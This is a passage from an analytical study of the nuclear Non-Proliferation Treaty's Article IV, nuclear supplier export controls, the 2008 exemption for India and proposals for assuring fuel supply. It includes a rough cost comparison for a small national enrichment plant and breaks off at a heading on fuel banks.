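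The liberty reading explains both why the two programmes were lawful and how they came about. Both countries developed enrichment themselves or found a willing seller, rather than invoking Article IV against a reluctant supplier. Under this reading, the freedom to build a centrifuge plant is worth a good deal to a country with Japan's industry but almost nothing to one without engineers. The proposal that Ford defended in 2005 would have preserved this gap by limiting sales of enrichment and reprocessing equipment to states that already had full-scale working plants. Ford said that no compliant state would face any "real or imagined discrimination", but a government that had kept the rules and started late might have disagreed.

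### Whether a refusal breaks a promise

Suppose a treaty member with a clean inspection record asks a supplier for a centrifuge plant, and the supplier refuses. On the full-cycle reading with its fourth premise, the supplier has broken its promise unless it can show that the buyer wants weapons. Without that premise, the refusal is lawful, but the supplier might still be at fault if it organised others to refuse as well, because that begins to obstruct the buyer's own freedom. Shaker came close to this view, objecting less to the content of the suppliers' early guidelines than to the suppliers writing them in secret and without the developing countries.

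On the purpose-limited reading, the supplier did nothing wrong and may even have had a duty to refuse. But Zarate's version also constrains suppliers, a point its supporters seldom dwell on. If suppliers may withhold the technology only because the buyer gets its benefits in some other way, then a supplier that refuses to provide the centrifuges and later cuts off the reactor fuel for unrelated political reasons has broken the promise.

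On the liberty reading, no single refusal is a breach. A supplier that refused everything to everyone would presumably violate the undertaking to facilitate, but it is unclear how much a supplier can refuse before it does so. The treaty has no court to decide the question, and review conferences work by consensus, so a supplier can block any finding against itself.

The drafting record and the treatment of Japan and Brazil both suggest that Article IV lets states enrich uranium under inspection but does not entitle them to buy from any particular seller. If that is correct, most refusals to sell enrichment technology do not break a legal promise. But in 1968 the excluded states heard more generous language, about a commitment to action and about materials they would be able to acquire. A government that joined partly because of this language has a grievance, even if it could not win a legal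 case.

The United States has tried to talk other countries out of enrichment and reprocessing even though the legal question is unsettled. In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, Cleary finds that Washington's interpretations of the treaty did not stop it from offering incentives or putting the wider relationship at risk to dissuade them. The idea of the treaty as a bargain did influence what it offered, especially assurances of fuel supply.

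## Conditions that nuclear suppliers set among themselves

If Article IV obliges no particular supplier to sell, a buyer's real access depends on the terms suppliers attach to their sales. The NPT sets only one condition. Article III bars parties from providing nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. Suppliers added the other conditions between 1971 and 2011, mostly in meetings that their customers did not attend.

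### The Zangger Committee's list

The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared". A centrifuge rotor clearly qualifies, but many pumps and valves have other uses. A government that interpreted the phrase strictly would lose orders to one that interpreted it loosely. In 1971, fifteen states began meeting in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on one interpretation. They wanted to meet the treaty's obligations "on a basis of fair commercial competition", according to the Zangger Committee's paper for this year's review conference (Zangger Committee, 2026).

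The suppliers drew up a "trigger list", so called because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. To buy listed items, a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty had to keep the material out of nuclear explosives, accept IAEA inspection, and re-export only to states that accepted inspection too.

The committee mainly added definitions. Its conditions applied to states outside the treaty, so they placed very little burden on treaty members. It also claimed no authority over anyone, and in a history reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), it describes its understandings as having "no status in international law". Each member declared that it would apply them through its own export laws, and most did so in identical letters to the IAEA.

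### The London guidelines

In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. India called the explosion peaceful, and its agreement with Canada had required only peaceful use. The Zangger Committee could not tighten the rules for all suppliers because France, a major exporter, had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. French companies were also negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. According to the Wilson Center, US officials worried that growing competition for reactor sales would spread the means to make bombs, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger authorised secret diplomacy to bring the exporters together.

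Seven governments, including France and the Soviet Union, met in London in 1975. Fifteen had joined by September 1977, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its *Guidelines for nuclear transfers adopted by the 15-nation Nuclear Suppliers' Group* (1977), which the IAEA published in 1978. The guidelines required buyers to rule out any nuclear explosive, whatever they called it. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* notes that the guidelines also covered transfers of technology for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water production. Buyers had to protect what they received against theft and get the supplier's consent before passing on the most sensitive items.

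Unlike the Zangger conditions, the London guidelines covered sales to every non-nuclear-weapon state, including those that had joined the treaty. A government that had renounced nuclear weapons and opened all its plants to inspectors now faced additional terms, set by a group that included a state outside the treaty. Much of the later complaint about supplier groups stems from this arrangement. The guidelines were still mild in one respect, because France and West Germany would not agree to require comprehensive safeguards. A buyer could therefore keep an uninspected plant next to an inspected one bought abroad.

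### The American act of 1978

The US Congress imposed that requirement on its own in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed in March 1978. The act made comprehensive safeguards a condition of continued American nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state. A country that kept inspectors out of even one plant it had built itself could lose American fuel for all its inspected reactors.

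The act also applied to existing contracts. An American company that had promised a customer decades of fuel still needed an export licence for each shipment, and the act added a condition that the customer's government had to meet before the company could get one. The condition took effect after about two years. The act also told the president to renegotiate existing cooperation agreements, partly to give the United States more say over the reprocessing of fuel it had supplied. The best-known disruption was to the fuel that the United States had agreed in 1963 to supply for India's reactors at Tarapur.

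There was a reasonable case for the condition. Congress gave notice, the president could waive the condition subject to a vote in Congress, and no government can sensibly promise to ignore what it learns about a customer over thirty years. But the condition also applied to buyers that had kept every promise in their original agreements. Any country that had planned a power programme around an American contract learned that the terms could change after it had built the reactor. The act treated Western Europe more leniently, letting shipments to Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, continue while the two sides negotiated over reprocessing. Successive presidents extended this arrangement into the 1990s.

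### Comprehensive safeguards from 1992

The London group was inactive from 1978 to 1991. It revived after inspectors found that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a secret weapons programme. The group's history, circulated as the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), describes how an unnamed treaty member had bought ordinary industrial equipment that no guideline covered and used it to build items on the trigger list. The suppliers therefore agreed at Warsaw in 1992 on a second list, which covers "dual-use" goods, meaning those with both nuclear and other uses.

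They also adopted the American act's main condition, that a non-nuclear-weapon state could buy trigger-list items only if it had comprehensive safeguards, but they treated earlier commitments differently. The current text, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), exempts contracts drawn up on or before 3 April 1992. For governments that joined later, the rule applies only to agreements made after they joined. The text also exempts supplies essential to the safe operation of existing plants.

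The 1992 rule also has better support from the states it binds than any other rule the suppliers have written. A committee at the NPT's 1990 review conference had recommended it, and in 1995 the treaty's parties adopted it as a principle for new supply arrangements, in the same package of decisions that extended the treaty indefinitely. Most of them had already accepted comprehensive safeguards, so the rule required nothing new of them. It also protected what they had gained in return for their commitments, because a state that stayed out of the treaty and refused full inspection could no longer buy the same reactors.

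### The 2011 criteria for enrichment and reprocessing

Until 2011 the NSG guidelines set few conditions on who could buy the most sensitive technology. Under the version published by the IAEA (2003), suppliers were to "exercise restraint" and encourage buyers to accept plants with foreign participation. Several NSG members had rejected the American proposal, which Ford defended in 2005, to sell only to countries with full-scale plants. In June 2011 the group, by then 46 governments, agreed on criteria for buyers instead. Hibbs (2011), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, called the agreement a "patchwork compromise". The chairman sent the revised text to the IAEA in July, and the agency circulated it to all its members in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011).

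The table gives the current wording of the conditions for a sale, along with two general clauses that also apply. The more objective ones come first.

| Condition | How much it leaves to the supplier |
|---|---|
| The buyer belongs to the NPT | Nothing; membership is public |
| It has comprehensive safeguards and an additional protocol or, until then, a regional inspection system approved by the IAEA's Board | Nothing |
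| It has no unresolved IAEA finding of a serious breach, and inspectors can do their work | Little; IAEA reports and Board decisions largely settle it |
| It follows the NSG guidelines and has reported effective export controls to the UN Security Council | Little |
| It has committed to IAEA safety standards and adheres to the safety conventions | Little |
| It is in "full compliance" with the NPT | Some; no court decides this |
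| It has an agreement with the supplier on non-explosive use, permanent safeguards and re-export | Much; the supplier has to sign |
| It has promised the supplier to apply security standards acceptable to both | Much |
| The supplier has consulted the buyer about its purposes and weighed "any relevant factors" | Everything |
| The supplier is satisfied that the sale will not contribute to proliferation | Everything |
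| The buyer meets any extra conditions in the supplier's national policy | Everything |

The regional alternative to the additional protocol suits Argentina and Brazil, which had not accepted the protocol but inspect each other through a joint agency. Both belong to the suppliers' group, which decides by consensus, so they could hold out for wording that fitted them. Egypt also objects to making the protocol a condition of cooperation, but it is not a member and could not block the group's decisions.

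The guidelines require suppliers to refuse a state that fails the listed objective criteria, but never require them to sell to one that meets them all. In an enrichment sale, the supplier should ask the buyer for a binding promise never to enrich above 20 percent. For established technologies, it should also supply equipment in a form that the buyer cannot copy, and avoid transferring the know-how to design or manufacture it. The buyer would therefore depend on the seller for its next plant.

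These criteria are still easier to plan around than "restraint", because a government can now see what would disqualify it. The guidelines also state that suppliers may not apply the special enrichment terms in a way that cancels the rights of eligible states, and they cite Article IV. But the supplier can still exercise discretion after the buyer has met the public conditions.

### The Non-Aligned case against supplier groups

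The Non-Aligned states argue that the suppliers' extra conditions are both unlawful and unfair. The legal argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The treaty itself sets the limits on the Article IV right: no weapons, and inspection under comprehensive safeguards.
2. The NSG has no authority under the treaty, so it cannot add limits that the parties never accepted.
3. Conditions such as the additional protocol do add limits, and suppliers should not impose them.

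*Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025), a brief by researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces this position through the Non-Aligned Movement's recent papers. It quotes the movement's preference for dealing with proliferation through "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements". The movement again called multilateralism the core principle for such negotiations in its *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026). Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna goes further in *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), accusing a group of states of trying to "demonise" parts of the right to a full national fuel cycle.

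The legal argument against these conditions is weaker than it looks because it treats a condition of sale as a limit on a right. On the liberty reading of Article IV, a supplier that requires the additional protocol does not restrict the buyer's right, since the buyer can still look for another seller.

Coordination among suppliers makes it harder for a refused buyer to find another seller. The NSG correctly replies that it has no mechanism for limiting supply and never votes on licences. But its members notify each other when they refuse a dual-use export, and they have agreed not to approve the same sale without first consulting the government that refused it. Under the guidelines, refusals by more than one member are also a reason for special caution over sensitive technology. A second supplier may therefore already know about the first refusal. This is sensible if the buyer is running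 a secret weapons programme, but a buyer refused by mistake or as a political favour has nowhere to appeal.

The complaint about fairness doesn't depend on how one reads Article IV. To join the NSG, a state should be able to supply items on the group's lists, so a country that only buys them has no obvious way to become a member. In 1995 a working group of treaty parties called for "wider participation in international consultations" on how suppliers write and review such guidelines. They were asking to take part in the drafting, not just to have the guidelines explained afterwards.

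### Controls as a condition of trade

Suppliers answer that without controls they would sell less. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a paper by eleven countries that all belong to the NSG, calls effective export controls "central to enabling cooperation". A government has good reason not to export a reactor if it cannot tell whether the reactor will serve a weapons programme, and after 1974 legislatures were inclined to ban sales outright. Common rules also protect a careful exporter from losing business to a careless one. Officials can approve shipments faster when a contract already contains the standard assurances. Treaty members have at times acknowledged this argument without endorsing it. The final document of the 2010 review conference attributes it to "numerous States" and adds that it is "the view of those States".

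The limited evidence on refusals favours the suppliers. The group says that few treaty members have ever been refused items on its lists and that almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes, but it publishes no figures to verify this. In the European Union, which does publish figures, member states refused 813 licences for dual-use goods of all kinds in 2022. The refused exports were worth 0.04 percent of the EU's total goods exports. But refusal figures leave out buyers who never applied because they expected to be turned down.

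Maletta and colleagues also cite studies of why civil nuclear power programmes succeed or fail. These mostly attribute the outcome to domestic politics and economics and tend not to mention export controls. Other studies find that countries with export controls trade more in high-technology goods. This may be partly because countries that start making such goods then have more reason to pass export laws.

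These points are good evidence that controls have not kept many treaty members from building reactors. They show much less about enrichment, which the controls are meant to restrict. The argument that trade needs trusted rules would apply equally to rules that buyers had helped to write. Maletta and colleagues object on practical grounds that a UN-wide body would probably also decide by consensus, and would be even slower to update long technical lists.

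### What the NSG has done about the complaint

The group has mostly responded by explaining its work. It held seminars in 1997 and 1999, opened a website in 2002, and now publishes a short reason for each change to its lists. Its chair visits governments outside the group, and the group held a joint meeting with African governments alongside its 2025 plenary in South Africa. In the IAEA circular, the members say they "understand the reasons" for concern about rules made without other states' participation, but deny that they seek to deprive anyone of technology.

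The SIPRI researchers describe the lists and guidance as public goods, free for any government to use. Few countries could track centrifuge parts and specialised valves on their own, and since 2004 a Security Council resolution has required all states to control such exports. By 2015 about 79 UN members had adopted nuclear control lists. A state can also declare that it will follow the guidelines without joining the group, though this gives it no rights in the group. Six states have done so: India, Israel, Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates.

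None of this changed who makes the decisions. The group has also become less open. Since 2022, its members have several times failed to agree even on a public statement after their annual meeting. Maletta and colleagues recommend regular transparency reports and real opportunities for outsiders to comment. Some members seem unconvinced by the group's defence of itself. In 2024, Belarus, Brazil, China, Kazakhstan, Russia and South Africa voted for a UN resolution critical of the export control groups, although Chinese anger at American technology controls was a large part of the motive for the resolution.

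### The exemption for India

In September 2008 the NSG allowed its members to sell reactors and fuel to India, which had nuclear weapons, had never signed the NPT and did not accept comprehensive safeguards. For the previous sixteen years, suppliers had told other countries that such sales required comprehensive safeguards. The group's history describes the 1995 endorsement of that rule as the "conviction of the international community".

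In return, India separated its civil nuclear plants from its military ones and accepted IAEA safeguards on the civil plants, with an additional protocol. It also promised to follow the NSG guidelines, support limits on the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, continue its moratorium on nuclear testing, and work towards a treaty ending production of bomb material. Suppliers may sell only to the inspected civil plants and must report the transfers they approve to the NSG.

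Supporters of the exemption had four main arguments. More than thirty years of refusals had neither disarmed India nor brought it into the treaty. The deal put more of India's nuclear industry under inspection, including 14 of the 22 power reactors it then had or was building. India had a good record of not selling weapons technology, unlike Pakistan, whose scientist A. Q. Khan had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Supporters also argued that the sales were lawful, because Article III of the treaty requires safeguards only on the supplied material and whatever the buyer produces with it.

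Opponents replied that India had obtained the main commercial benefit of treaty membership without accepting its obligations. Indonesia had renounced nuclear weapons and opened everything to inspectors, while India kept its weapons and chose which plants to open. Imported fuel would also free India's scarce domestic uranium for bombs, since the civil reactors would no longer need it. India's testing moratorium was voluntary, and the NSG's decision provided for members to meet if necessary but did not automatically cut off supply after a test. The exemption may have been lawful, but it contradicted the principle that the treaty's members had adopted in 1995.

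The best argument for the exemption is that it extended inspections, but this would justify a rule open to any country that did the same. The NSG wrote its decision for India by name, so Pakistan and Israel could not qualify by taking the same steps. It is also hard to tell whether India received the exemption because of its conduct or its new friendship with Washington. The decision is among the clearest failures to treat like states alike in the suppliers' record.

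The decision also divided members within the group. The United States pressed for it while others hesitated to reverse such a basic rule, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to give way. The rule had already failed to stop Russia, which shipped fuel to India in January 2001 after 32 of the group's 34 members had declared that this would contradict Russia's commitments.

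Pakistan has complained of special treatment for India ever since, and it found its own supplier in China. After joining the NSG in 2004, China built more reactors at Pakistan's Chashma site, arguing that an agreement from before it joined covered them. Other members doubted this, but they had just made a much larger exception for India. India and Pakistan both later applied to join the group, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that members refused them because neither belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

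The 2011 criteria slightly narrowed what India could buy under its exemption. The exemption covers only sales that satisfy all other guidelines "as revised", and the revised guidelines reserve enrichment and reprocessing technology for treaty members. India protested that this diluted the 2008 decision. Treaty members therefore still had one advantage over countries that stayed out, though only in a technology that suppliers were very unlikely to sell them.

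In a 2025 paper on safeguards, the Non-Aligned Movement insisted that states outside the NPT must join it and accept comprehensive safeguards before receiving any nuclear cooperation. The movement's treaty members are asking for stricter control than suppliers now apply, and have not used the Indian precedent to seek looser rules. India helped found the movement but has no part in its NPT papers because it never joined the treaty. The members benefit from the rule because every exception reduces the value of their own decision to give up nuclear weapons. But they also defend it as a rule they agreed to in 1995, which they have never done for the additional protocol or the 2011 criteria.

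## Promises that fuel supply will not be cut off

A country that meets the suppliers' conditions and buys a reactor can still lose its fuel supply if a foreign government refuses an export licence. A fuel supply assurance promises a state in good standing that it will still get fuel if politics interrupts its normal supply. Buyers began asking for such promises after three disputes in the 1970s and early 1980s.

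### The interruptions behind the demand

For years the US government was the only seller of uranium enrichment to the non-communist world. *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986), a law article, notes that this let it set prices and conditions freely. By the summer of 1974 it had contracts to supply reactors with a combined capacity of 323,000 megawatts. According to a transcript published by the NRC, its three plants could serve no more than this even after planned improvements, so it stopped taking orders. Customers without a contract had to wait for new American capacity or find another supplier. The U.S. State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group* warned that delay and uncertainty were pushing foreign customers towards other suppliers and programmes of their own.

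India's complaint was about one power station, at Tarapur, near Bombay. A minister told the lower house of parliament, the Lok Sabha (1981), that in 1963 the United States had agreed to supply the station's enriched uranium until 1993, and India had agreed to use no other enriched uranium there. Deliveries began to run late in 1975, the year after India's nuclear test. In March 1978 Prime Minister Morarji Desai told the Lok Sabha (1978) that a shipment of 7.6 tonnes, due the previous September, was late because the US Congress was considering the bill that became the 1978 act. President Carter had promised the Indian parliament in January that the fuel would come, and his administration had recommended the export licence. But the NRC, whose approval was needed, reportedly put off its decision.

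India's foreign minister told the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1982), that the United States had proposed in July 1982 that France take over the deliveries. France did so until the agreement ran out in 1993, then declined to continue. Some Indian officials saw the refusal as pressure to join the NPT, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993). On the American side, the Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* argued that India was in breach of the agreement and that Washington could suspend the French deliveries until India promised to meet its obligations. It also expressed concern that India would treat plutonium made from the later shipments as free of all restrictions.

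In the 1970s Iran joined Eurodif, a consortium that enriched uranium at one plant in France and divided the output among its five member countries according to their investments. Iran also lent about $1 billion towards the project. After the 1979 revolution the new government abandoned most of its planned reactors and stopped paying. It later wanted both its money and its uranium, and its dispute with France lasted until a 1991 settlement, which brought Iran money but no fuel. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005) describes the case as a commercial problem. Like Italy, Iran had committed itself to more enriched uranium than it could use. Iranian officials have long cited the case as proof that even a part-owner cannot count on its fuel. Both accounts are partly right, since Iran first abandoned the purchase and France later refused to revive it.

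### What an assurance covers

Most later proposals follow the definition given by Charles Curtis, who chaired an IAEA meeting on fuel supply assurances in September 2006. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a study from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), quotes him as describing an assurance as a back-up to the commercial market for "instances of interruption for political reasons". An assurance does not cover commercial or technical failures, so a buyer facing a price rise, a bankrupt supplier or a broken-down plant has to solve the problem in the market. Nor does it protect a state that has broken its safeguards agreement, because the controls are meant to stop deliveries in that case.

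This definition leaves out most of the disputes that created the demand for such promises. The United States stopped taking new orders because its plants were full. India had not accepted comprehensive safeguards, so it would have failed the usual test of good standing. Iran's trouble with Eurodif began when Iran no longer wanted the uranium. The definition would cover a country with a clean inspection record whose supplier stops deliveries over a border dispute or a UN vote.

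Most proposals have the IAEA decide whether a supply interruption was political and whether the buyer is in good standing, which could mean a decision by either its Board of Governors or its Director General. Bruno Pellaud, a former deputy head of the agency, warned that an influential Board member that had refused a delivery would "do its utmost" to keep the IAEA from replacing the fuel. He therefore wanted the Board to write the rules in advance and the agency's staff to apply them.

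### From a diverse market to a shared plant

A market with several competing sellers is the weakest form of assurance, but it has been enough for most buyers. The IAEA expert group cites a Finnish power plant that bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies within two years. Buyers can also mix long and short contracts and keep spare fuel at home. Around 2004, the world's plants could supply about 50 million units of enrichment a year, while demand was 38 million. But four companies did most of the enrichment for the world market, and each needed its government's permission to export. The market divided further in 2024, when the United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium, with temporary waivers, and Russia restricted its exports to the United States.

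Under back-up contracts, the sellers also promise to cover for one another. In 2006 a working group of the World Nuclear Association, which included the four companies, proposed that if political pressure stopped one of them from delivering, the others would fill the gap in equal shares. The main weakness, according to UNIDIR, is that companies cannot promise to ignore an embargo by their own governments. Someone would also have to pay them to keep spare capacity.

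Government guarantees directly address the risk of an embargo. Under a 2006 British proposal for "enrichment bonds", a government would consent to the export in advance, so the political decision would be made at a calmer time. Once the IAEA had found that the buyer met the conditions, the government could no longer stop its enrichment company from supplying. Such guarantees are hard to arrange because a state that sells uranium or equipment often keeps a right to approve where the material goes next. One delivery may therefore need approval from several governments, and the IAEA's experts did not expect them to give up their rights readily.

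A physical reserve is stronger still because the uranium already exists. The experts thought uranium hexafluoride was the most practical form to store, since it keeps well and can be made into fuel for many kinds of reactor. But it is also the easiest form to enrich further for a bomb. Finished fuel would be harder to misuse this way, but manufacturers tailor it to a particular reactor, so the reserve would have to stock far too many types. A buyer that draws on hexafluoride still has to find a company willing to turn it into fuel.

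The location and ownership of a reserve matter a great deal. In a "virtual" reserve, suppliers only pledge to provide uranium when asked, which the IAEA group said leaves the material in "precisely those countries that are trusted least" by the buyers. In 2005 the United States offered to dilute 17 tonnes of highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel for a reserve, but planned to keep ownership. Congress could therefore pass laws restricting the fuel's use, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA, Leading Nations Push for Fuel Assurances*. The IAEA and Russia later set up their own reserves partly to avoid this problem.

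The protection that shared ownership of an enrichment plant gives a partner's fuel supply depends on where the plant is. Urenco, owned by British, Dutch and German partners, has plants in all three countries. A partner that left could keep running the plant on its own soil, though it would struggle to make new centrifuges. Eurodif kept its plant and its technology in France. The IAEA group credits it with giving its European partners "irrevocable security of supply". Iran, the only partner outside Europe, did not get that security. The Eurodif model is better for non-proliferation because the other owners never learn to enrich uranium, but this also means they cannot enrich their own if the host cuts them off.

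### The Committee on Assurances of Supply

Governments had already tried to negotiate a general assurance in the 1980s. The IAEA's Board created the Committee on Assurances of Supply in June 1980 to find ways to make supply more predictable, consistent with "mutually acceptable considerations of non-proliferation". About fifty states attended and agreed to make every effort to decide by consensus. One working group drafted principles for nuclear cooperation while another designed an emergency mechanism. The United Nations' *Preparation of the Conference* (1982) reported that after five sessions the committee saw "good prospects" for agreement on the principles.

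The good prospects came to nothing, mainly because the members disagreed about what a buyer should have to accept. Fischer's history of the IAEA describes their positions. All the main suppliers wanted safeguards at least on what they sold and on the material made with it. The United States, Canada, Australia and the Scandinavian countries wanted safeguards on everything the buyer had. Importers outside the NPT wanted as few restrictions as possible, and some would have preferred no safeguards at all. Even some treaty members still resented the 1978 act.

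An emergency mechanism might have been possible without settling all this. But according to the IAEA expert group, many countries with no nuclear power refused any piecemeal agreement. They had no reactors to fuel, so a back-up supply offered them little, while a statement of principles might have strengthened their claim to technology. Meanwhile, countries with reactors were losing interest in a back-up. Orders for new reactors slowed after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and fuel became a buyers' market.

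The committee stopped work in 1987 without agreeing on the principles or the mechanism. That September, Iran's delegate told the agency's General Conference that developing countries benefited less from nuclear energy the more they fulfilled their obligations under treaties such as the NPT. The delegate gave the committee's failure as an example, according to the IAEA's *Provisional Record of the Two Hundred and Ninety-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1988). Importers were partly to blame for the failure, since some had wanted assured supply with almost no inspection.

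### The proposals of 2003 to 2006

The idea of guaranteeing fuel supply returned after inspectors exposed Iran's enrichment programme and investigators uncovered A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. The four main proposals differed most in what they required of states that already had enrichment plants.

| Proposal | What the buyer accepts | What happens to suppliers' own plants | Who runs the assurance |
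|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamed ElBaradei, IAEA Director General, October 2003 | No national enrichment or reprocessing | The same rule applies to them | Left open |
| President Bush, February 2004 | Renounces enrichment and reprocessing | Nothing | The exporting states |
| IAEA expert group, February 2005 | No enrichment or reprocessing at least during the supply contract, and an additional protocol | Owners may convert them to shared plants | Several options, including the IAEA as guarantor |
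| Six supplier governments, June 2006 | Is not pursuing enrichment or reprocessing, and has an additional protocol | Nothing | The IAEA judges and the suppliers deliver |

ElBaradei wanted all civilian enrichment and reprocessing done in plants under multinational control, with supply assured for legitimate users. Buyers would give up their national plants, and so would the United States, France and Russia. The International Peace Institute's *Nuclear Energy, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament* lists the obstacles, including an unwilling industry and doubts that equal treatment would last. Discussion soon narrowed to fuel supply, the part of the proposal that required the least from suppliers.

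Bush's offer was much less equal. It combined the limits on equipment sales that Ford later defended with a promise of reliable fuel at reasonable cost to states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. Buyers would permanently give up the option to enrich or reprocess in return for a promise that the sellers would administer themselves.

The expert group ElBaradei appointed sought a compromise. It thought that if membership was voluntary, buyers would join for the economic and political benefits. The group warned that a binding ban on national plants would change the bargain in the NPT. Non-nuclear-weapon states would probably accept such a ban only if it applied to everyone and came with further steps towards disarmament.

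The 2006 concept came from France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It would have worked as follows:

1. A political interruption stops a buyer's supply, and the buyer cannot repair the contract through normal commercial means.
2. The buyer or its supplier's government asks the IAEA for help.
3. The IAEA checks that the cause was not commercial or technical. It also checks that the buyer has comprehensive safeguards and an additional protocol, has no exceptional safeguards issues outstanding, meets safety and security standards, and is not pursuing sensitive fuel activities.
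4. The IAEA helps the buyer find another supplier.
5. If none can deliver, governments release uranium from reserves.

The promise behind step 4 was weak. Supplier governments "should endeavor" to allow exports, subject to their own laws, and would commit "in principle" not to oppose exports by others. A parliament could still have blocked a shipment.

Even what the buyer had to give up was unclear. UNIDIR reads the concept as not requiring states to forgo enrichment, since it only limited eligibility to those not pursuing it. According to Arms Control Today, the American mission in Vienna described the condition as "renunciation". A country without an enrichment plant can still decide to build one later, and renouncing enrichment would mean giving up that option. Curtis insisted that users of an assurance would not have to forfeit any Article IV rights, but a government that had heard the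 American description had reason to doubt this.

Proposals that divide the world into suppliers and customers can also make countries want to become suppliers while they still can. UNIDIR reports that Argentina, Australia, Canada and South Africa expressed interest in enrichment around this time. It attributes this partly to the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, a separate American plan from 2006 that at first would have required customers to promise not to enrich uranium. The United States later dropped that requirement.

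### When a national plant would be worth building

The case for an assurance depends partly on the claim that a small enrichment plant is a poor investment. A rough calculation for a country with one 1,000-megawatt reactor shows when that is true.

By Holdren's figures, a reactor of about this size needs 146,000 units of enrichment a year, enough to produce roughly 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5 percent. The IAEA expert group puts the 2005 market price at $90 to $110 per unit. At $100 per unit, the enrichment costs $14.6 million a year.

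Owners publish little about what their plants cost, so the cost of a small one has to be estimated from its size. Urenco's planned American plant was to produce 3 million units a year, about twenty times what this country needs. Engineers often assume that a plant's cost rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6. If the large plant can produce at the market price, each unit from the small plant would then cost about 3.3 times that price. The difference may be smaller for centrifuge plants because they consist of many identical machines, and an exponent of 0.8 gives a multiple of 1.8. A cost of $200 to $300 per unit is therefore plausible, not counting the years of work needed to develop the centrifuges.

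A reactor running 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If replacement electricity costs 3 cents more per kilowatt-hour, losing a year's output costs $237 million. If the country has to burn expensive oil and pays 10 cents more, the loss is $788 million. The plant breaks even when

chance of losing a year's output = extra yearly cost of the plant ÷ cost of losing a year's output

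| Cost per unit at the national plant | Extra cost per year | Break-even chance if power costs 3 cents more | Break-even chance if power costs 10 cents more |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $14.6 million | 6.2 percent a year | 1.9 percent a year |
| $300 | $29.2 million | 12.3 percent a year | 3.7 percent a year |

At $300 per unit and the lower price of replacement power, the plant would be worth its cost only if the government expected fuel cutoffs to cost it a full year of output about once every eight years. The International Peace Institute describes political denial of fuel as rare, so the plant is a bad bargain for an ordinary buyer.

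Spare fuel is also much cheaper insurance than an enrichment plant. If a year's supply of finished fuel costs $50 million, keeping it in reserve costs about $4 million a year in interest at 8 percent. The reactor could then run through roughly the first year of a cut-off, so the plant would help only in longer ones. Even then, the plant would need some 235 tonnes of natural uranium a year and a factory to make the fuel, and a country with neither would still depend on foreign suppliers.

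The result depends on the size of the programme. Ten reactors would need a plant about half the size of Urenco's. By the same 0.6 rule, its units would cost about $133 each, and the break-even chance would fall to around 2 percent a year even with the cheaper replacement power. This helps explain why Japan wanted its own enrichment. Prices have risen since 2005, but the comparison depends more on the ratios than on the dollar amounts.

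A government that expects to quarrel with its suppliers may not consider a risk of 12 percent a year high. It may also value the option of making weapons, which the calculation does not include.

### Buyers under suspicion

The governments with most reason to fear a cut-off are often those that suppliers suspect of wanting nuclear weapons. Under the six-supplier concept, a buyer that loses its supply because of this suspicion may also be ineligible for the back-up. Buyers with spotless records qualify for the assurance but hardly need it, because they can find another seller on the market. UNIDIR makes this criticism and suggests easing the eligibility conditions to attract what it calls less "virtuous" countries.

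Suppliers can reasonably reply that an assurance covering states under serious suspicion would oblige them to fuel a programme they thought might be military, and would weaken one of the few penalties for breaking the rules. They can also say that the promise was meant to prevent cut-offs over quarrels unrelated to proliferation. UNIDIR adds that once a reliable alternative exists, a state will find it harder to justify having its own plant, so insisting on one may alert others to its intentions.

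This works well for a state that inspectors have caught cheating and for a state that nobody suspects. It works less well for a state about which inspectors have an unresolved question. Resolving it may take years, and the government that cut off the fuel may be the one that raised it. If any serious open question suspends the assurance, a supplier can defeat the promise without proving its allegation. If eligibility lasts until the Board finds a breach, the buyer is protected, but suppliers risk fuelling a state that turns out to have broken the rules.

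The second rule seems better for reactor fuel, because the fuel is of little use for making a bomb without an enrichment plant, and suppliers could still refuse to sell anything more sensitive. The IAEA experts' list of buyers' conditions included a "neutral and fair process" for deciding who was in good standing. The six suppliers gave that decision to the IAEA, without specifying whether its Board or its staff would make it, but set the criteria themselves.

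## Fuel banks in Kazakhstan and Russia

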